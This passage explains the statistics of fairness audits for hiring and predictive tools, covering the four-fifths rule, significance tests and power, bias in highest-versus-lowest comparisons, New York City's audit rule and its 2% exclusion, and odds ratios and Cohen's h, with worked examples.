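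Data from a longer period can show whether the disparity is statistically significant. If the tool produced three more batches exactly like the first, group B would have eight successes among 160 applicants and group A 400 among 4,000. Quadrupling the data doubles the number of standard errors between the estimate and parity, from 1.0 to 2.1, which is enough for significance at the usual 5% level. But pooling the batches only works if the tool and the applicants stay much the same. An employer that retrained the model between batches would be averaging the results of two different tools.

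If an employer fails to keep the required records and employs fewer members of a group than the relevant labor market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, an official 1979 commentary on the Guidelines, gives the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and three of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio is 0.75. Hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would change the rates to 18.75% and 20%, reversing their order. Where a single different choice would do this, the agencies considered it generally inappropriate to demand validation or take enforcement action. A lower rate that persisted over time would still count as adverse impact.

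This minimum is sensible but low. The screening tool does not qualify for it, because reversing the order of its groups takes two swaps, even though chance easily explains its result. Courts have gone further. Raghavan and Kim cite decisions by three federal appeals courts, including *Fudge v. City of Providence Fire Department* (1985) and *Mems v. City of St. Paul* (2000), in which a ratio below four-fifths did not establish disparate impact. They say this is most likely when samples are small.

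### Testing for significance instead

A significance test replaces the fixed limit with one that depends on the size of the groups. The null hypothesis is that the true rates are equal, and the p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the measured one if that is true. If the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

In the *two-proportion z test*, the auditor pools both groups to estimate one common rate, calculates the standard error of the difference at that rate, and counts how many standard errors the measured difference is from zero. On the bell curve, the 5% level corresponds to 1.96 standard errors, which agencies and courts often round to two. The screening tool's difference is 1.04 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.30, so a fair tool would produce a difference at least this large in about 30% of audits.

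*Fisher's exact test* does not rely on the bell curve. It takes the totals as given, here 102 successes among 1,040 applicants, and calculates how likely each split of the successes between the groups would be if chance alone distributed them. Group B's 40 applicants would get two or fewer successes 23% of the time. Adding the probability of six or more successes, each of which is at least as unlikely as two, gives a p-value of 0.42.

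The tests also give different results for the two firms. For the firm with ten applicants of each sex, the z test gives a p-value of 0.61, and Fisher's test gives 1 because five hires cannot be split more evenly than three and two. For the firm with 100 of each, the p-values are 0.10 and 0.14. The evidence is stronger for the larger firm, as Raghavan and Kim intended, but still not significant at the 5% level. With rates of 30% and 20%, the difference becomes significant in a z test at about 145 applicants of each sex.

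A test of this kind has the same hypothesis, no disparity, whether the auditor uses the ratio or the difference, because the difference is 0 exactly when the ratio is 1. The choice of measure matters only when the auditor tolerates some gap and wants to know whether the true gap exceeds it. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* points out that a test of zero difference can't be used to evaluate any ratio other than 1.

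An auditor who tolerates any ratio of at least 0.8 has to test whether p_B is below 0.8 × p_A. For the tool, 0.8 × p_A is 8%. The estimate of p_B is 3 points below that, with a standard error of 3.5 points, which is too little evidence to show that the true ratio is below 0.8. An auditor who tolerates a difference of up to 10 points has nothing to test, because the measured difference is already within that limit.

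### The price in missed disparities

Reducing false alarms means missing more disparities. The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a real disparity. The next table compares the four-fifths limit with an exact test at the 5% level. Group A's measured rate is again exactly 10%. Group B's true rate is either 10%, so that every flag is a false alarm, or 5%, so that every flag is correct.

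| Method | People in group B | Flags group B if successes number at most | Flagged when the true rate is 10% | Flagged when the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio below 0.8 | 40 | 3 | 42% | 86% |
| Exact test | 40 | 0 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Ratio below 0.8 | 400 | 31 | 7.5% | 99% |
| Exact test | 400 | 28 | 2.4% | 97% |

With 400 people, the exact test cuts the false alarm rate by two-thirds with almost no loss of power. With 40, neither method is very useful. The four-fifths limit catches most tools that halve group B's chances, but it also flags four in ten fair tools, so an unfair tool is only about twice as likely to be flagged as a fair one. The exact test rarely flags a fair tool, but it misses the unfair one 87% of the time.

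With 40 people, the exact test has a false alarm rate of 1.5% rather than 5%, because counts are whole numbers. A two-sided 5% test allows 2.5% in each direction. A fair tool produces no successes 1.5% of the time and at most one success 8% of the time, so the cutoff must be zero successes. Statisticians call the test conservative because its false alarm rate is less than half of the permitted 5%.

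Several studies have measured this trade-off, and *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* summarizes their findings. Greenberg (1979) calculated both kinds of error for the four-fifths rule soon after the agencies adopted it. He found that strict use of the rule tends to push the false alarm rate above 5% without greatly reducing the number of missed disparities. Boardman (1979) repeated the analysis for employers that do not fix the number of hires in advance and reached similar conclusions. The rows for 400 people show the same pattern. In the rows for 40 people, the false alarm rate is very high, but the rule catches far more real disparities than the test does.

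Morris and Lobsenz (2000) compared the test of the difference with a test based on the log ratio and found that both have low power at the 5% level. They suggested using a higher significance level or a one-tailed test, which looks for a gap in only one direction. In the example with 40 people, a one-tailed test at 5% changes nothing, because one success or none is still too likely under parity. At 10%, the cutoff rises to one success and the chance of detecting the unfair tool rises from 13% to 40%, with a false alarm rate of 8%. Morris and Lobsenz mainly proposed reporting the ratio with a confidence interval, so that readers can see how uncertain it is.

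Collins and Morris (2008) asked whether methods designed for small samples should replace the z test, and concluded that continuing to use the z test was reasonably well justified. However, no test can make up for information that a small sample does not contain.

### How small is too small

For any rejection rate, there is a group size below which no result could be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues) calls this a resolution limit. For each group size, the paper calculates how many members a model would have to reject before its method, which uses Bayesian inference for small groups, found a disadvantage at the 5% level.

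For the disparity to be significant in a group of ten, the model must reject at least six members if it rejects 30% of people overall, eight if it rejects 40%, and nine if it rejects 50%. If it rejects 90% overall, as the screening tool does, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members for the disparity to be significant.

A short calculation explains that last figure. If the chance of rejection is 90%, the chance that all 35 members of a group fail is 0.9^35, or almost exactly 2.5%, which is the share that a two-sided 5% test allows in one direction. For any positive rate p, the smallest usable group is roughly the n that solves

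- (1 − p)^n = 0.025

When the outcome is rare, the minimum group size n is approximately 3.7/p, which is about 180 people if the tool advances 2% of applicants and about 370 if it advances 1%. At these sizes, a test can detect only total exclusion. Group B, with 40 applicants, is just past the minimum for a rate of 10%. Its result is not significant because it had two successes, and even one would have been enough to prevent significance.

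This is why a fixed minimum such as 30 people gives little protection. An auditor who skips every group smaller than that would still test group B, which can produce a significant result in only one way. A minimum based on the expected count of positives would be better, since that count determines the limit at low rates.

An auditor who can collect new data should calculate the sample size in advance. Singh and colleagues give a formula for this. Let τ be the difference the auditor wants to be able to detect, t the largest difference the auditor tolerates, and σ_A and σ_B the square roots of p_A(1 − p_A) and p_B(1 − p_B). With the best split between the groups, the total number of people needed is

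- n = ((z_1 + z_2) × (σ_A + σ_B) / (τ − t))²

Here z_1 is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and z_2 is 0.84 for a power of 80%. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between τ and t, so halving that gap quadruples the required sample.

One worked example is a model that uses census survey data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. It predicts this for 34.8% of Black people and 44.0% of white people. Detecting that gap of about 9 points, with no tolerance, takes 855 people in roughly equal numbers. Comparing the groups' true positive rates, where the gap is 11 points, takes 1,379, because only people who actually earn more than $50,000 count toward that measure. Black people made up 2,562 of the 38,869 records in the data. With a random sample in those proportions instead of balanced groups, the first comparison would take about 3,400 people.

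For the screening tool's rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives about 840 applicants, of whom about 355 should come from group B. An auditor with 1,000 applicants from group A needs about 208 from group B, five times as many as the audit had.

An audit that tolerates a gap needs a larger sample. If the auditor tolerates a difference of 2 points, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.8 at this reference rate, the total rises from 840 to about 2,340. Testing the ratio against 0.8 directly takes about 1,830. If the auditor tolerates 10 points, no sample is large enough, because the true difference is only 5 points. The choice of measure made no difference to the test of parity, but it determines whether an audit that tolerates a gap is feasible.

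The formula slightly overestimates the sample sizes needed because Singh and colleagues use the two-sided value of 1.96 to test for a gap in only one direction. Using 1.64 instead would reduce every sample size by about a fifth.

An auditor needs less data for rare outcomes when holding the difference between two groups' rates constant, but more when holding the ratio constant. Raghavan and Kim observe that differences are easier to detect when rates are close to 0 or 1, and they compare rates of 0.1% and 5.1% with rates of 50% and 55%. Both gaps are 5 points, but by Singh and colleagues' formula the first takes about 200 people to detect and the second about 3,100. With the ratio fixed at 0.5, rates of 40% and 20% take about 155 people, and rates of 2% and 1% take about 4,500. Selective processes are usually closer to the fixed-ratio case, because a tool that advances 2% of one group cannot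 advance another at a rate 5 points lower.

A null hypothesis of parity also favors developers with little data, because their audits will rarely produce a significant result. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company auditing its own model might reverse the hypotheses, so that the test must show that the gap is within the tolerated range. A small sample then makes the model less likely to pass. The screening tool would fail such a test with a tolerance of 10 points, because the 95% interval for its difference runs from −2 to +12.

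### Large groups and weighted limits

Large groups have the reverse problem, because a test can detect disparities too small to matter. If a tool advances 10% of group A and 9.5% of group B, the ratio is 0.95, which few people would call a serious disparity. With about 27,000 applicants in each group, the difference would still be significant at the 5% level. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a significant result can reflect sample size as much as discrimination, and they note that courts consider effect size as well as significance.

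Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 0.1 on the difference, using data on American incomes, and found both kinds of disagreement. For one small group, the difference exceeded the limit but the test found no violation. For one large group, the difference was below 0.1 but the test found a violation. They treat the second result as a success for the test. An auditor who chose 0.1 because smaller gaps seemed unimportant would disagree, since a statistically significant gap is probably real but may still be too small to matter.

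Another approach, proposed by Kearns and colleagues and discussed by Ferrara and colleagues, multiplies the difference by the group's share of the population and compares the product with a fixed limit. This reduces false alarms in small groups, but it also makes their disadvantages hard to detect. Group B makes up 3.8% of the tool's applicants, so its 5-point difference shrinks to about 0.2 points. Even if the tool rejected everyone in group B, the product would be less than 0.4 points. Ferrara and colleagues plotted these weighted scores for income and reoffending data and found that no single limit separated the groups with significant disparities from the rest.

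### Combining a test with both limits

The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which enforced anti-discrimination rules on companies with federal contracts, tried to address these failures by combining the methods. Its 2020 rule, *Nondiscrimination Obligations of Federal Contractors and Subcontractors*, set the bands for the ratio and the difference described earlier. OFCCP used those bands to judge a disparity's practical importance only if the disparity was statistically significant, meaning at least two standard errors from zero or a p-value of 0.05 or less.

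In its published advice to contractors, OFCCP says that its standard test for pools of 30 or more people is the two-proportion z test, and that it generally would not pursue a ratio below 0.8 unless the disparity was both statistically and practically significant.

The screening tool would not get past the first step, although its ratio is in the most serious band. After four identical batches, the ratio and the difference would be unchanged, but the added data would put the difference 2.1 standard errors from zero. The ratio would then make enforcement very likely.

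The sequence has a logical gap because the test establishes that the true ratio is probably not 1, while the bands treat the measured ratio as exact. After four batches, the tool's measured ratio would be only 1.7 standard errors below the 0.8 limit, so the data would show a disparity but not, by the same standard of two standard errors, a ratio below 0.8. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* makes this point about the rule in general, noting that a defendant could attribute the measured ratio to chance. It recommends testing the ratio against 0.8 or reporting a one-sided confidence interval for it. This would be more rigorous but would take a sample more than twice as large, as the calculation for the screening tool shows.

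These limits no longer apply to hiring by race or sex. The department amended the 2020 rule in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the 1965 order on which this part of OFCCP's work was based. OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the remaining regulations under that order on October 26, 2026, including the department's copy of the 1978 Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the federal regulatory agenda projected that the EEOC would take final action on rescinding its own copy in November 2026, effective January 2027.

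## Comparisons between the highest and lowest of several groups

The calculations so far compare two groups that the auditor named before seeing any results. Most audits cover more than two groups, and the headline figure usually compares the two with the highest and lowest measured rates. Fairlearn's difference and ratio work this way, and the four-fifths rule divides every group's rate by the highest one. A group can have the highest rate because the process favors it or because of chance. Choosing the highest and lowest rates after seeing the results tends to select groups whose rates are extreme partly by chance, especially small groups, because their rates vary the most by chance.

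### Five groups with the same true rate

Suppose the screening tool handles five groups of 50 applicants and gives everyone a 10% chance of advancing. On average, five people advance from each group. The numbers advancing in a typical batch might be 3, 4, 5, 5 and 8, so the measured rates run from 6% to 16%. The highest and lowest rates differ by 10 percentage points, and the ratio of the lowest to the highest is 0.375, although the tool treats all five groups alike.

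Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/50), or 4.2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of five independent draws averages 1.16 standard errors above the true value, and the lowest averages 1.16 below it. The expected gap is therefore

- average gap ≈ 2.33 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the five groups, the gap between the highest and lowest rates averages 9.9 points. The highest rate averages about 15% and the lowest about 5%, so the lowest is roughly a third of the highest. Exact binomial probabilities give almost the same gap, 9.7 points.

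About 99% of these audits would find a ratio below 0.8, and 34% would find a difference above 10 points. If the auditor had chosen two of the groups in advance, the ratio of the first to the second would still fall below 0.8 about a third of the time, but the average difference would be zero.

Adding groups makes the problem worse. With ten groups of 50, the average gap between the highest and lowest rates is about 13 points. Increasing the size of the groups reduces the problem only slowly. With five groups of 1,000, the average gap falls to 2.2 points, but the lowest rate is still typically only 0.8 of the highest.

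A significance test does not help if the auditor applies it only to the two extreme groups. With five equal groups, the highest and lowest rates differ by more than 1.96 standard errors in about 29% of fair audits, not 5%. Requiring a difference of 2.73 standard errors, a correction known as Tukey's range test, brings false alarms back to 5%. The auditor can also test all five groups at once with a chi-squared test. For the batch of 3, 4, 5, 5 and 8, this gives a p-value of 0.54, so there is no evidence of disparity.

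When group sizes differ, the smallest group usually has the highest or lowest measured rate. Suppose four groups have 1,000 applicants each and a fifth has 40, all with a true rate of 10%. The small group would have the highest or lowest measured rate in about four out of five audits. If size made no difference, it would do so in two out of five.

### Why the usual summaries overstate disparity

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward bias affects many measures. They examined six measures of how much a rate varies across groups, including the difference between the highest and lowest rates, the ratio between them, the largest distance from the average, the average distance from the average, and the variance across groups.

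The proof is simplest for the variance. Each measured rate is the true rate plus a chance error, and squaring the deviations turns errors in either direction into positive amounts. If σ_k² is the sampling variance of group k's rate, then

- average measured variance = true variance + average of the σ_k²

In the example of five equal groups, the true variance is zero, but the measured variance averages 0.0018. Its square root is 4.2 points, so the groups appear to differ by about that much. For the measures based on distance from the average, Lum and colleagues used Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average absolute value of a noisy quantity is at least the absolute value of its average.

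The results for the highest-versus-lowest measures come from simulations, though a short argument also covers the difference. The gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is always at least as large as the measured gap between the two groups whose true rates are highest and lowest. That second gap is correct on average, so the first must be too large on average.

The simulations divided 5,000 people evenly among five to 150 groups, with true rates spaced evenly from some lower bound up to 0.9. Averaged over 1,000 runs, all six measures overstated the disparity. The bias grew with the number of groups because each group was smaller. A developer who measured a model's accuracy across 15 age groups and 40 languages could therefore conclude that it was less fair across languages than across ages, even if the true variation was the same. The developer might then add an unnecessary fairness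 constraint and lose accuracy for everyone. Lum and colleagues note that the pattern could differ if people were spread unevenly, since a few tiny groups can add more noise than many medium-sized ones.

### Correcting for chance twice

Given the formula for the variance, one can correct the measured variance by subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies have used it since the 1980s. In the batch of 3, 4, 5, 5 and 8, the measured variance is 0.0014 and the average estimated sampling variance is 0.0018. The difference is negative, so by convention the corrected estimate is zero.

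A single corrected number still needs an interval, and the obvious way to get one is to bootstrap it. Lum and colleagues found that this fails. The original data already contain one layer of chance error. Resampling from them adds another layer of about the same size, so a correction that removes one layer leaves the other in place. For a group of n people with true rate p, the variance of a resampled rate is

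- 2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

which is nearly twice the usual p(1 − p)/n. Their *double-corrected* estimator removes both layers:

1. Resample each group with replacement, keeping its size fixed, and calculate its rate in the new sample.
2. Calculate the variance of these rates across the groups.
3. Put each group's resampled rate into the formula above in place of p.
4. Average the results over the groups and subtract the average from the variance in step 2.
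5. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the answers as the interval.

The method was tested on simulated data for 5,000 people in 100 groups, with either 50 people in each group or between 10 and 90. The true rates were either 0.8 in every group or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance over 1,000 simulated data sets.

| Group sizes | True rates | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
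|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Different | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Different | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the ordinary bootstrap never once produced an interval that included equality.

Lum and colleagues then used Adult, a standard data set of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census database. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on the rest. White people made up 86% of the test records, while American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9%, or about 130 people. The oldest of eight age groups made up 0.1%, or about 15 people.

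The true positive rate is the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies. For both race and age, the uncorrected intervals for variation in this rate excluded zero, while the double-corrected intervals included it. An auditor using the uncorrected method would have reported a clear disparity that the data cannot establish. The corrected result does not show that the model is fair, because the data are also compatible with some real variation.

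The correction works poorly for the smallest groups because it estimates each group's noise from the group's own measured rate. A group of one person always has a rate of 0% or 100%, so its estimated noise is zero and the method makes no allowance for noise in the noisiest groups. Lum and colleagues point out that many combinations of race and ten-year age band in the Adult data contain a single person. The method also corrects only the variance, so it doesn't produce a corrected ratio or difference that an auditor could compare with 0.8 or 0.1.

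Later work has mostly changed what auditors report. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, publishes each ratio with the group sizes and the result of a chi-squared test, or Fisher's exact test for small samples. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes that every audit report nine items, including the gap across combined groups, such as race and sex together, alongside the gap for each characteristic alone. The combined gap would expose disparities that a single characteristic hides. But some of the increase over the single-characteristic gap will be due to chance, and the combined gap can never be smaller, because each single-characteristic rate is an average of the combined groups' rates.

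### New York City's denominator

New York City requires a comparison with the highest rate in audits of automated hiring tools. Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation, which took effect that July. The *impact ratio* is a category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. Auditors calculate it separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample.

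The rule sets no minimum ratio, but readers of the published summaries naturally compare the ratios with 0.8. The rule's worked examples show how small groups can affect that comparison.

In one example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and each category's scoring rate is the share of its applicants who score above the overall median. Among the 14 categories that combine sex with race or ethnicity, the highest rate is 75%, found in both the group of 16 Hispanic men and the group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Dividing each category's rate by this highest rate gives ten categories a ratio below 0.8. About half of all applicants score above the median by definition, so a category with a typical rate of 50% gets a ratio of only 0.67. If every applicant had a 50% chance of scoring above the median, at least one of the 14 categories would still reach 75% in about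 82% of audits.

Each group's rate is divided by the highest rate, so a small group whose rate is high by chance can make all the others look disadvantaged. If the fourth Pacific Islander man had also scored above the median, and the median had stayed the same, the top rate would have been 100% and the ratios for all 13 other categories would have fallen below 0.8. Basing the highest rate on so few people also makes every ratio noisy, for the reasons given in the discussion of sampling variance.

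The usual alternative is to name a reference group in advance, but this can hide a disadvantage if that group is not the most favored one. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, keeps the city's method and divides by the selection rate of the highest group instead of a white male reference group. It also counts how often a decision changes when only the name on a profile changes. Because this count compares each profile with itself, it does not depend on which group has the highest rate.

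### The 2% exclusion

To deal with small groups, section 5-301(d) of New York City's rule lets auditors leave any category that makes up under 2% of the audit data out of the impact-ratio calculations. The published summary must then give the auditor's justification, the number of applicants in the category and its selection or scoring rate. This exclusion is not in the law itself. The city added it to the final rule after public comments in which, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the audit firm Holistic AI raised problems with small samples.

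In the rule's other main example, the exclusion could remove the only ratio below 0.8. A résumé-screening tool assesses 2,571 applicants, and white men have the highest rate of the combined categories, at 52.2%. Seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.789. If one more advanced, the ratio would be 0.90. An auditor could leave out this ratio because these women are only 0.7% of the applicants.

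There is a reasonable case for excluding the group. Nobody can tell from 17 people whether the tool disadvantages them, and a published ratio of 0.789 could lead readers to think they can. The lawyers Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, also describe the exclusion as consistent with the federal Uniform Guidelines. The summary still has to show the group's count and rate, so readers can work out the missing ratio.

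Critics of the exclusion argue that it often leaves out the people the law is meant to protect. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), auditors at the firm Eticas.ai, call for the city to remove it in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They compare the 2% limit with census figures for New York: American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 0.2% of the city's population, and Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders about 0.04%. People of two or more races pass 2% as a whole, but neither the men nor the women do separately. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) cites the same limit as an example of how small size keeps groups out of fairness research. It suggests that auditors collect qualitative evidence when a group is too small for statistics.

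A limit based on a group's share of the data also uses the wrong quantity, because precision depends on the number of people in the group. In the culture-fit example, 2% of 168 applicants is about three, so the rule would not let an auditor exclude even the two groups of four. In a pool of a million applicants with the same makeup as the city, more than 2,000 would be American Indian or Alaska Native. An auditor could estimate a 10% selection rate for them with a standard error of 0.7 points, but could still leave them out because their share, about 0.2%, would stay below 2% however large the pool became. A minimum expected count of positives would avoid this problem, as would smoothing, which keeps small groups in the audit by adjusting their rates.

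### How auditors have applied the rule

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The 2% exclusion frequently left American Indian or Alaska Native and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants without a published ratio. They also cite an earlier study of 13 reports, in which information was missing for 20% of ratios, mainly those of Indigenous groups.

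Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from breakdowns by race, or by race and sex together, where groups are smaller and more numerous, and none came from comparing men and women overall. Real racial disparities would produce this pattern, but so would chance. In 41% of the sets of results with low ratios, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. In the rest, both the disadvantaged group and the comparison group varied without a clear trend, as they would if chance determined which groups had the highest and lowest rates. The published audits give no confidence intervals, which could show whether chance explains each tool's low ratios, because the rule does not require them.

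Auditors also used different denominators. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible when the denominator is the highest rate. Most of those audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining data sometimes made another group the denominator. One other audit seems to have chosen its comparison group only from categories above 2% of the data, so a smaller category with a higher rate had a ratio above 1. It is unclear from the rule whether a category that the auditor excludes can still be the denominator. Keeping it out of the denominator is sensible because it stops a tiny group from lowering every other group's ratio, but the published definition still refers to the most selected category.

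Missing demographic data can greatly change the ratios for small groups. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all of these applicants belonged to one group. In the city's résumé-screening example, which has 250 such applicants, the ratio for the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84 by their method. They acknowledge that assigning all of these applicants to one group is an extreme assumption. Under it, 70% of ratios in the real audits could fall below 0.8, compared with 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same makeup as the others.

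The city has done little to correct such problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller found enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because the department's compliance reviews were inaccurate.

### Eight defendants in the COMPAS data

A small group can also make a remedy appear to fail. In September 2026 Narla published a test of Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which leaves a trained model unchanged but gives each group its own score cutoff to bring the groups' rates closer together. The test covered eight evaluations, in areas from lending to education, with up to three types of model in each. Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups and set no minimum group size.

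In one evaluation using the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, the 1,235 test records included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. At least one of these two groups had the highest or lowest value in every COMPAS result. A group of one can only have a rate of 0% or 100%. The effect was clearest in the *equalized odds difference*, which is the largest gap between groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. For one model, before any adjustment, it was 1.000, the worst possible value, but 0.296 without the eight defendants.

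The demographic parity differences, published as a measure of fairness for the whole data set, also apparently depended on how many people in a group of seven each model flagged. After the adjustment, they were 0.714 for two of the models and 0.571 for the third, which equal five-sevenths and four-sevenths to three decimal places. Gaps of this size arise when one group has seven people and the other has a rate of 0% or 100%.

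Narla recalculated the gaps using only groups with at least 30 test records. The other data set affected was Folktables, recent census survey data on income, where 30 of the 20,000 test records belonged to two Indigenous categories. The table shows the demographic parity difference before and after the adjustment.

| Data | Model | All groups | Groups of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.545 to 0.714 | 0.385 to 0.187 |
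| COMPAS | Random forest | 0.568 to 0.714 | 0.202 to 0.163 |
| COMPAS | Gradient boosting | 0.857 to 0.571 | 0.361 to 0.200 |
| Folktables | Logistic regression | 0.301 to 0.348 | 0.301 to 0.114 |
| Folktables | Random forest | 0.290 to 0.193 | 0.276 to 0.177 |
| Folktables | Gradient boosting | 0.302 to 0.373 | 0.302 to 0.078 |

The adjustment seemed to increase the gap in four of the six cases when all groups were included, but it reduced the gap in all six when the smallest groups were excluded. Across the eight evaluations, excluding those groups raised the number of successes among the 14 cases with large initial gaps from nine to 13. A developer who relied on the figures for all groups would have rejected an adjustment that narrowed the gaps among more than 99% of the people in the test.

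Dropping the small groups makes the comparison more reliable, but it leaves out Native American defendants, whose single test record is too little to show how the model treats them. A minimum group size of 30 is also low. The Folktables results include 33 Pacific Islanders, and the ratio of their rate to that of white respondents under gradient boosting rose from 0.72 to 1.03 after an adjustment that aimed to equalize error rates. One different prediction would move the Pacific Islander rate by 3 percentage points.

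The same results include 214 American Indian respondents, or 1.1% of the test records, and their ratio before the adjustment was 0.61. New York's 2% limit would have let an auditor leave out that ratio, while a minimum of 30 people keeps the group in the audit.

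## Odds ratios, arcsine differences and shortfall counts

The ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts, the difference shrinks as outcomes get rarer, and neither measure gives a number of people. Employment lawyers and statisticians have used three other measures to avoid these problems: the odds ratio, Cohen's h and the shortfall.

### The odds ratio

The odds of an outcome are the share of people who receive it divided by the share who do not. The screening tool advances 10% of group A and rejects 90%, so the odds of advancing are 10/90, or 0.111. For group B they are 5/95, or 0.053. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

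- odds ratio = [p_B / (1 − p_B)] / [p_A / (1 − p_A)]

The tool's odds ratio is 0.47 for advancement and 2.11 for rejection, which are reciprocals before rounding. The ratio of rates doesn't have this symmetry, since it is 0.5 for advancement and 1.06 for rejection. The odds ratio for advancement is 0.5 divided by 1.06, so switching outcomes inverts it.

In Boston's hair tests, Black officers were 4.7 times as likely as white officers to fail and 0.99 times as likely to pass. The odds ratio is 4.8 for failing and its reciprocal, 0.21, for passing. When one outcome is rare in both groups, the odds ratio is close to the ratio for that outcome, because the ratio for the common outcome is near 1 and dividing by it changes little. Using the odds ratio in such cases amounts to choosing the more dramatic of the two ratios.

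When neither outcome is rare, the odds ratio is much further from parity than the ratio. If 90% of group A and 75% of group B pass a test, the ratio is 0.83 and the odds ratio is 0.33. Reading 0.33 as "a third as likely to pass" would greatly overstate the disparity. The four-fifths limit has no fixed equivalent in odds, because a ratio of exactly 0.8 gives an odds ratio of 0.78 when group A's rate is 10%, 0.67 when it is 50% and 0.29 when it is 90%. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* cites a 2009 review of medical statistics that prefers the ratio for this reason, unless the outcome is so rare that the two agree.

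A less obvious problem with odds ratios is that combining departments can move them closer to parity. Suppose an employer has two departments, and half of each group applies to each. The first hires 90% of group A and 75% of group B, and the second hires 25% and 10%. The odds ratio is 0.33 in each department but 0.55 for the whole company. The Berkeley admissions pattern doesn't explain this change, because both groups apply to the two departments in the same proportions. The difference in hiring rates is 15 percentage points in each department and overall, and the company-wide ratio of hiring rates, 0.74, lies between the departments' 0.83 and 0.40.

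Small counts are as damaging here as they are for the ratio. The variance of the log odds ratio is approximately

- 1/x_A + 1/(n_A − x_A) + 1/x_B + 1/(n_B − x_B)

For the tool, the variance of the log odds ratio is 0.537, of which group B's two successes contribute 0.5. The standard error is 0.73, slightly more than the log ratio's 0.70, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.11 to 1.99. If one group has no successes, the odds ratio is zero or undefined, as is the ratio.

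### Cohen's h

Cohen's h, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen popularized, transforms each rate before subtracting:

- h = 2 × arcsin(√p_A) − 2 × arcsin(√p_B)

The arcsine is the angle that has a given sine, here in radians. The tool's rates become 0.644 and 0.451, so h is 0.19. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A gap of 5 percentage points gives an h of 0.10 between rates of 50% and 45%, 0.19 between 10% and 5%, and 0.45 between 5% and zero. Cohen's h therefore gives more weight to gaps between rare outcomes than the difference does, and unlike the ratio, it is always defined. At the threshold where the police face recognition software had false positives in 0.6% of searches for Black volunteers and none for white volunteers, the ratio was undefined and h was 0.16.

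Its main attraction is its variance. By the delta method, the variance of a transformed rate is the original variance, p(1 − p)/n, times the square of the curve's slope. The slope of 2 × arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the rates cancel, leaving

- variance of h ≈ 1/n_A + 1/n_B

The standard error of h for the tool is √(1/1,000 + 1/40), or 0.16, and the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.51. The standard error depends only on the group sizes, so an auditor can calculate it before seeing any decisions, which makes planning easy. Detecting an h of 0.19 with 80% power takes about 423 people in each group, or 846 in all. Singh and colleagues' formula for the difference gave about 840.

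The approximation fails when the expected count of positives is small. For a group of 40, the formula gives each transformed rate a standard error of 0.158. Exact binomial probabilities give about 0.17 at a true rate of 10%, 0.20 at 5%, 0.13 at 0.5% and 0.06 at 0.1%. The formula therefore understates the standard error for moderately rare outcomes and overstates it for extremely rare ones, where almost every group has no positives and the estimate rarely changes.

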